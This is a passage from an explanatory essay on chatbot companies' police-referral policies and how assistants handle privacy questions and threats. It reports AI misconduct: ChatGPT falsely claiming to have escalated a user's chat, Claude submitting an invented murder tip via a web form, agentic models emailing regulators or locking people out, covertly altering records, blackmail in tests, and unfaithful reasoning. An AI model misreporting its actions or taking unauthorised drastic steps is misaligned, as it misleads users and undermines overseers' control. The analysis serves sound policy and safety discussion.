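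The broad reading of OpenAI's documents is at least as natural as the narrow one. OpenAI says it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, but it doesn't say that it does so *only* then. The notice can be read as describing when OpenAI will call the police, and the policy as describing when it may.

Microsoft's policies conflict in a similar way. The company was the only one of the six that both named the types of information it sends and said it limits the amount. It promises to report only "limited information", though that could still be more than the police need. The promise appears in a company-wide Q&A about government requests, and nothing there shows that it covers Copilot chats. The privacy statement does cover Copilot, but it allows Microsoft to disclose users' content to protect public safety and doesn't mention this limit.

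Cheon and colleagues suggest that companies add a sentence to the broad clauses saying that referrals follow the criteria in the safety notice. A company that already applies the narrow rules would lose almost nothing by adding it. Without such a sentence, a company can expand its referrals without changing its privacy policy. When OpenAI first described its referrals in 2025, critics in Futurism's report feared that pressure from governments, companies and the public would lead to such an expansion.

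Stanford researchers had already found that companies scatter important information across many documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from six developers, with Amazon in place of xAI, to find out how they used chats to train their models. All six appeared to train on chats by default. The researchers needed six documents to understand OpenAI's practices alone, and nearly every company disclosed practices in linked pages that it had left out of its main policy. Those pages usually added detail, so a patient reader could piece together an answer about training, but the same reader may find two conflicting answers about police referrals.

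### Changes since the study

Cheon and colleagues collected the documents between 9 and 12 October, but companies often revise them. Five of the six companies had updated their main privacy policies since late August. xAI updated its policy again on 11 October, without changing the relevant clauses. Anthropic had scheduled a new usage policy for 12 November. It mentions monitoring but sets no conditions for reporting users to outsiders.

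*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) found that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals were "almost entirely outside public view". OpenAI has since published its quarterly count of referrals. This is progress, but users can't learn from a count what would get them reported.

Companies can also disclose important changes first where few users would look. OpenAI described its looser threshold in a letter to a Canadian minister, then in its April safety notice, but left it out of the privacy policy it updated five months later.

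### Telling users before and after

King and colleagues cite research estimating that people would need hundreds of hours to read the privacy policies that apply to them, so even a clear rule would reach few users if it were buried in a policy. A provider could instead put a short notice in the chat window, such as "If you seem about to seriously hurt someone else, our staff may read this chat and send the relevant part to the police." If the Lee County woman had seen that notice before she started typing, she would at least have known that other people might read her diary.

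People can also ask the chatbot. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe an industry in which accountability is spread among executives and system designers. They put the same five questions to older and newer chatbots from four companies, three American and one Chinese, and compared the answers about user safety. They acknowledge that four chatbots can't represent the industry. Their method captures what a user might learn by asking, which can differ badly from what the company has committed to in its documents, as it did when a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep everything private.

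Users get less notice when a company refers their chat to the police than when the police request it. Every company except xAI says it normally tells users about government requests for their data. Google and Meta add that if an emergency delays this notice, they will give it later. None of the six makes a similar promise about its own referrals. A user will usually be told if the police obtain their chat with a warrant, but may not be told if a company reports them without a judge's involvement. This is the wrong way round, because the user reported by a company has had less protection.

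Notice matters most to people the police look into and then drop, since people who are arrested will find out anyway. A novelist who doesn't know that a murder scene is now in a police file, for example, can't ask anyone to correct the record.

The strongest objection to notifying users is that it could put someone in danger. A stalker who learns that his chats were reported may blame the woman he is stalking. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until the risk has passed. They would also let a company withhold notice if it would increase the danger or obstruct an investigation, provided the company records its reasons. But the company often won't know when the danger is over, because the police don't have to tell it. It could instead notify users after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the police give a reason to wait longer.

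### A judge between referral and punishment

No company policy can control what prosecutors do with a chat once they have it. Cheon and colleagues propose that a court separately review a referred conversation before the state uses it to punish the author for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

The model is a US law that protects records of treatment for drug and alcohol addiction. Nobody can use these records against the patient in a criminal case without the patient's consent or a court order. The researchers present the law only as an analogy, because a general-purpose assistant isn't a treatment programme.

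A judge could ask whether the referral met the first four criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. In Lee County, the judge would want to know whether the woman had really bought a gun. Prosecutors could have used Zhou's chats as evidence of stalking without this review, but they would have needed it to punish the chats themselves as threats. His texts to his former girlfriend would have helped them show that he had done more than write to ChatGPT.

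Before a chat could be used for a conviction, the review would examine whether the company had good reason to report the user and whether the user had done anything beyond writing the words. Prosecutors could object that courts already decide whether words amount to a criminal threat, but a threats trial doesn't normally examine the company's reasons or require any further act. The review is also a compromise, since de Mello Barreto's proposal for catastrophic misuse would let the police use reported data only for prevention.

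Prosecutors might get around the review by seizing the same chat from the user's laptop. Legislators would have to decide whether the protection covered every copy of the conversation or only the one the company sent. If it covered only that one, the review would do little for anyone whose devices the police could search. Victims would also be harmed if a court blocked the prosecution of a frightening and sincere threat because the company handled the referral badly. A judge should be able to allow such a case when other evidence supports the charge.

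### Are there good reasons to be vague?

Companies may be vague because an attacker who knew the rules could avoid triggering them. This is a good reason to keep detection methods secret, and Cheon and colleagues don't ask companies to publish their algorithms. It is a weaker reason to hide the facts that matter to reviewers. If attackers knew that reviewers considered weapon purchases, some would avoid mentioning them, but many people can already guess this. Nobody could evade detection by learning that a person makes the final decision, that the police receive only an excerpt, or that the company tells users afterwards.

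Companies also can't foresee every dangerous conversation, so a rigid list would eventually miss one. A published exception for unusual cases would solve much of this problem. OpenAI and Meta are already more specific about the alerts they send to parents and trusted contacts. Meta, for instance, says what kinds of conversation lead to an alert and that a person will review flagged chats first. Calling the police has more serious consequences, so users need at least as much detail about it.

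Liability is probably the hardest reason for vagueness to overcome. If OpenAI promised to report anyone who described buying a gun for an attack and then missed such a message, the victims' families could quote the promise in court. A vague rule gives them less to quote. But it protects the company while leaving users worse off, and OpenAI's "credible and imminent" standard did not keep it from being sued over Tumbler Ridge.

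Companies may therefore stay vague unless the law makes them disclose more. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, wants governments to require AI companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. Owen and Hayes, in their memo for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also want companies to explain how they handle referrals across borders. None of the documents in the six-company study mentions different referral criteria for different countries, so a user in Seoul can't tell from them whether a report would go first to the Korean police or to the FBI.

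Requiring companies to publish their police referral rules would also avoid a problem with requiring them to report users. In The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Yahoo's security chief warns that compulsory reporting could conflict with constitutional limits on government searches. A company can publish its policy without searching anyone's chats.

But disclosure alone wouldn't make the rules good. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab recommends that Canadian authorities negotiate agreements with AI companies and bring more mental health and police expertise into their detection protocols. He prefers this to imposing duties without the guidance companies need to carry them out. Such agreements would be more useful to users if they were public. Legislators could also reduce the fear of liability by protecting companies that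 publish a reasonable rule and follow it in good faith, much as California protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

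## How the assistant should act when its logs can be used against the user

Few people read a company's policy on police referral, but anyone can ask the assistant about it, and many will believe the answer. Assistants have already made opposite mistakes. In 2025 ChatGPT falsely told a man it had reported their conversation, and in July 2026 Claude sent the police a tip about a murder it had no information about.

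### An invented report and an invented tip

Allan Brooks, who ran a small business in Canada, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him he had found a mathematical formula of enormous importance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole exchange of more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that once Brooks realised ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It also claimed to have submitted several critical flags, though it could do neither. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claims so convincing that he asked the company, which confirmed they were false.

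Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. They mostly sent generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. Someone who believed ChatGPT had already raised the alarm might not have written at all. In an emergency that mistake could be fatal, because a person who has taken an overdose may stop looking for help if an assistant claims an ambulance is on its way. Brooks is now suing OpenAI in California, according to Tech Justice Law Project.

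The Philadelphia incident happened during an automated test in which Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip it submitted, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

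The tip went to the site's spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Claude was not reporting a user, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing sample text. But the text reads like a witness statement, and it could waste a detective's time or point to an innocent person whether or not the model meant any harm. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the wrongful submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action Anthropic had found.

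### What the companies tell their models to do

Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave in a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Both companies revise these documents from time to time. This table summarises the constitution published in January 2026 and the Model Spec of December 2025:

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
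|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Claude should basically never lie or create a false impression, even with true statements. It may decline to answer. | By default, the assistant should not mislead users, either with false statements or by withholding something that would change their understanding. |
| Privacy | Claude should give weight to people's privacy and their freedom from undue surveillance. | The assistant should not reveal private information about people. |
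| Acting against users | A business that uses Claude can restrict what it does, but can't turn it against the users' basic interests. | The assistant may not pursue goals of its own beyond its instructions. |
| Danger to life | Claude should always be willing to point users to emergency services. | The assistant should urge the user to avoid harm and seek help, but do nothing beyond talking to the user. |
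| Reporting wrongdoing | For now, Claude should basically rule out reporting to outsiders without authorisation. | The assistant must not act as an enforcer of the law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. |

OpenAI's honesty rule covers what the assistant has done and can do, so ChatGPT's claims to Brooks broke it. Anthropic acknowledges that a good human professional might sometimes go to the authorities, but it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough to let it do the same.

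Neither document gives the assistant specific instructions on how to describe staff review or police referral, or when to mention them. An assistant could follow every rule in the table and never report anyone, yet still draw out a confession that the company then sends to the police.

### "Is this private?"

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether anyone else will see what he is about to write. If he is suicidal, falsely assuring him that no one will might keep him talking. The patients who hid suicidal thoughts from their clinics often feared an overreaction, and mentioning reviewers could make him fear the same. If he stops writing, the assistant can't suggest a crisis line or ask whether he is safe.

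But he is asking so that he can decide what to reveal. A lie takes that decision away from him and exposes him to the consequences he was trying to avoid. Such lies would also stop working after the first well-publicised arrest of someone an assistant had promised secrecy, and people would then have reason to doubt true reassurances too.

The assistant should therefore tell the truth, which is harder than it sounds because it usually doesn't know the whole truth. It may have no way to check whether software has flagged the chat, whether a reviewer has opened it or whether the user's employer can export it. Brinsa makes the point in a heading of *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*: "Claude doesn't know either". For an ordinary ChatGPT account, an accurate answer might be:

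> This chat isn't completely private. Software checks chats for signs of danger, and staff may read the ones it flags. OpenAI may contact the police if someone seems about to hurt another person. I can't see whether anyone has looked at this chat.

If the man's worry is about suicide, ChatGPT should also tell him that OpenAI has said it does not refer such cases to the police. This is more reassuring than what many users probably imagine. But the policy could change after the model's training ends, so OpenAI should write the answer in the model's instructions and keep it up to date. A model without the facts may make them up, as ChatGPT did with Brooks.

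### Warning people before they confess

Answering truthfully when asked doesn't help people who never think to ask. The woman in Lee County who treated Claude as a diary apparently had no idea that staff could read what she wrote.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the outset, unless that isn't feasible or would be harmful. *Estelle v. Smith* (1981) concerned a psychiatrist who examined Ernest Smith in jail to see whether he was fit to stand trial for murder, then told the sentencing jury that Smith would remain dangerous. The US Supreme Court agreed with lower courts that the death sentence could not stand, partly because nobody had warned Smith that the state could use his words against him at sentencing. The ruling binds the state, not private companies, but many chatbot users are in a similar position to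 Smith, who was speaking to someone who appeared to be there for another purpose.

A therapist gives the warning once, to a patient who has come to talk about personal matters, but an assistant would have to warn hundreds of millions of people who mostly want recipes and help with emails, or guess who is about to confess. By the time it can guess reliably, the person has often already confessed. A warning in the middle of an outburst can also sound like a threat, and could end a conversation that was calming the user down. Someone planning an attack would also learn from the warnings to stop typing.

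The short notice in the chat window suggested earlier would avoid most of these problems, since nobody would feel singled out. The assistant would then need to correct the user only when they show a misunderstanding, for example by writing "I can say this here because nobody will ever read it". OpenAI already asks for something close to this when it tells its models not to withhold information that would change a user's understanding.

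The timing of a privacy warning should depend on whether anyone is in danger now. If a user writes that he needs to get something off his chest about a fire he started ten years ago, the assistant can explain the limits of privacy before he goes on without making anyone less safe. If he writes that he is outside his ex-wife's house with petrol, the assistant should first try to get him to leave. An earlier warning might have helped him legally, but it is still right to put his ex-wife's safety first. Delaying the warning would be hard to defend, though, if the assistant used the delay to collect more details than it needed.

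### Questions that complete a case

When someone makes a threat, a crisis counsellor will often ask whom they want to hurt, how, and when, to judge how urgent the danger is. OpenAI used to require the same three details before it would refer a user to the police, so an assistant that asks the counsellor's questions may unintentionally gather evidence against the user.

The assistant can learn very little from one angry sentence, which is a reason to ask about it. Asking will also clear many users. Suppose a woman says she could strangle her boss. If the assistant doesn't ask about it, a reviewer has only that remark. If it asks and she explains that he is in another country and she is applying for other jobs, the reviewer can dismiss the exchange within seconds.

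However, a counsellor can judge the caller's voice, stay on the line and send a crisis team, whereas the assistant can only write another reply, and the user's answers stay on the provider's servers. The assistant's questions may also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. If it asks a man who was only venting how he would do it, he may invent a method, which then looks like planning. The danger is greater if the police receive only the user's half of the log, as they did with Darren Zhou.

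A reasonable test for asking a question is whether the answer would change what the assistant writes next. "Is he in the house with you?" passes, because if he is, the assistant should suggest that one of them leave. "How would you do it?" usually fails, because the advice would be the same whatever the answer. Sometimes the assistant can make a suggestion instead of asking. For example, if it urges the user to leave any weapons with a neighbour tonight, he may get a gun out of the house without having to say he owns one.

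The provider also must not use the assistant as an investigator. If the model asked about targets and dates to make reviewers' work easier, a user who believes he is getting support would be answering questions written for the reviewers. OpenAI's rule against looking for problems beyond the danger under discussion helps here, but it doesn't settle how far a model may go in exploring that danger.

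### When a safety note has changed the answer

The warehouse worker from the earlier example asks ChatGPT how to open a gun safe. ChatGPT refuses because a safety summary records his threat against the foreman. Should it tell him about the summary?

If it doesn't, he can't correct a mistake. He may also wrongly conclude that ChatGPT doesn't know how to open a safe, and both companies tell their models to avoid creating that kind of false impression. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution explicitly says that Claude should not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best.

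There are also good reasons for the assistant not to tell users about the notes kept on them. A man who does mean to shoot his foreman would learn what to leave out next time. A woman who was suicidal last month and now asks about painkillers might find it humiliating to learn that the company has kept a note about her.

These arguments concern different pieces of information. ChatGPT can always say that it is holding something back, since the user needs to know that to look elsewhere. It can usually add that earlier conversations affected the answer. The note's wording is more sensitive, and users could read and correct it on a separate page, with exceptions for serious threats. An attacker would learn a little from being told that earlier conversations affected the answer, but a refusal to answer an ordinary question about a safe already gives him a strong hint.

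The model may not be the right part of the system to make these disclosures. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models that used hints inserted into test questions mentioned those hints in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These are old models, but the result shows why a provider shouldn't assume that a model can report what influenced it. The software that supplies the safety note could reliably display a fixed message beside the answer whenever it adds one. This would also prevent the opposite error, in which a model attributes its answer to a note that doesn't exist.

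### Should the assistant contact the police itself?

An ordinary chatbot can't phone anyone, but a growing number of assistants can send emails and fill in forms. Researchers have tested what these assistants do when they find evidence of wrongdoing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports the best-known result. Testers gave the model access to a command line, told it to act boldly, and showed it evidence of serious misconduct by the people it worked for. It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking people out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test, where its employer was a fictional drug company that had falsified trial data, it wrote to US regulators.

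*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several companies and found that their reporting rates differed widely. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged moral behaviour, and less often when they had a complicated task or an obvious alternative to reporting. Anthropic found a more troubling pattern in October 2025 while demonstrating Petri, its automated testing tool. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that the test described as harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to the situation's resemblance to a scandal without checking whether anyone was being harmed.

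In more recent case studies, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions less openly, by altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript or coaching a person to act for them. The coaching matters for any ban on reporting, because a model that can't contact the authorities may be able to persuade a colleague to do it. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on its older tests, in which models resorted to blackmail. Most of this research stages misconduct inside organisations, so we can't use it to estimate how often a model would report a private user who made a threat.

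People who want assistants to be able to call the police can point to how long a company can take to report a threat. Anthropic waited more than three and a half days before reporting the man who threatened its chief executive. If a user writes that he is standing outside someone's bedroom with a knife, there is no time to wait for a reviewer, and we would think very badly of a human who read that message and did nothing. If software made the call, it would also mean that no stranger had to read the rest of the user's chat.

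But software also flags people wrongly, about 900,000 a week in the invented example of 900 million users. Without human reviewers, each of those flags could become a call to the police. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly warns of false positives "going through the roof and endangering living people" if models report their users. A model can also invent the evidence, as Claude did in Philadelphia.

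For now, the argument against is much stronger. Whether that changes depends partly on how accurate models become. But even with more accurate models, an officer who receives a report would need someone who can answer questions about it, and anyone harmed by a false report would need someone to hold responsible.

OpenAI, rather than ChatGPT, decides whether to notify the police, but a user who finds officers at his door will probably feel that ChatGPT reported him. Leaving the decision to the company still protects him if a person reads the conversation and has the authority not to call.

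It also leaves room for faster help. An assistant could display a button that calls the emergency services, so that the user decides whether to call. A provider could let the model move a conversation to the front of the reviewers' queue. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to report concerns through a channel that an authorized person has approved, although it doesn't discuss using one against the person Claude is talking to. If OpenAI had built such a channel, ChatGPT could have reported its conversation with Brooks, as it falsely told him it had.

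### "I could kill my brother"

At half past one in the morning, a man writes to an assistant that his brother has taken money from their mother again, and that he could kill him. People often say this about a brother, and nearly all of them mean that they are furious. The assistant could reply in several ways:

- **Refuse:** "I can't help with that. If someone is in danger, call the emergency services."
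- **Warn:** "Before you go on, you should know that staff may read this chat and pass it to the police."
- **Investigate:** "How would you do it? Do you have a weapon? When will you next see him?"
- **Calm:** "That sounds infuriating, especially when it's your mother's money. Do you feel you might actually hurt him tonight? If so, please get away from him now and call the emergency services or a crisis line. If not, tell me what happened."

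| Reply | What it does for the brother | What it does for the user | What it does to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Very little, because the man is as angry as before | Leaves him alone, with a threat on record and nothing to explain it | He learns not to mention anger again |
| Warn | May deter an attack, or may only end the conversation | Stops him from incriminating himself, but may frighten him | Honest, but easily mistaken for a threat |
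| Investigate | Gives reviewers more to act on if the danger is real | Invites him to imagine an attack and put it in writing | Survives only until he learns who else can read his answers |
| Calm | Gives the best chance of a quiet night, but can't stop a determined attacker | Gives him help and a chance to make clear that he doesn't mean it | Survives if the assistant also answers truthfully about privacy |

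The fourth reply asks one direct question, and what the assistant should do next depends on the answer. If the man writes that he would never touch his brother, he and the assistant can talk about the money, and a reviewer who later opens the flagged chat will see why nobody needs to call the police. If he writes that his brother is asleep in the next room and he has a knife in his hand, the assistant should drop every other subject and try to get him to put the knife down, leave the house and phone for help. The provider's reviewers should see that message immediately.

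Assistants can't be relied on to write the fourth reply. Jared Moore, a researcher interviewed by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that chatbots tend to defer to users and prolong conversations, and have no good way to slow a conversation down or direct an unstable person to help. Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning* describes tests in which eight of ten chatbots were willing to help a simulated attacker and only Claude actively discouraged the attack. Those tests involved requests for help with violence, which should be easier to recognise than the intentions of a man who might only be angry with his brother.

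An assistant's first replies can matter a great deal. In April 2025 Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with several mental health conditions, told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Nolan writes that ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his anger, and only later tried to calm him and suggested he get help. Taylor also clashed that day with his father, who called the police hoping that a psychiatrist would assess his son. Taylor reportedly ran at the officers with a knife, and they killed him. A better first reply might not have changed the outcome, but ChatGPT's replies were the only part of that day that OpenAI controlled directly.

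The fourth reply doesn't mention reviewers or the police, so it gives the man less warning than the second. If he has seen a clear notice in the chat window, the omission is fairly easy to defend. Without one, the assistant is relying on his ignorance, even if its motives are good. It should at least raise the subject once he is calmer and before he tells it anything more that could incriminate him.

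He may also ask, "Are you going to report me?" ChatGPT should answer that it can't contact anyone itself, but that OpenAI's staff may read the chat and call the police if they believe he is about to hurt someone. It should also tell him that he and his brother should spend the night apart. It shouldn't promise that it would never report him, or try to scare him away from his brother by claiming that it already has.
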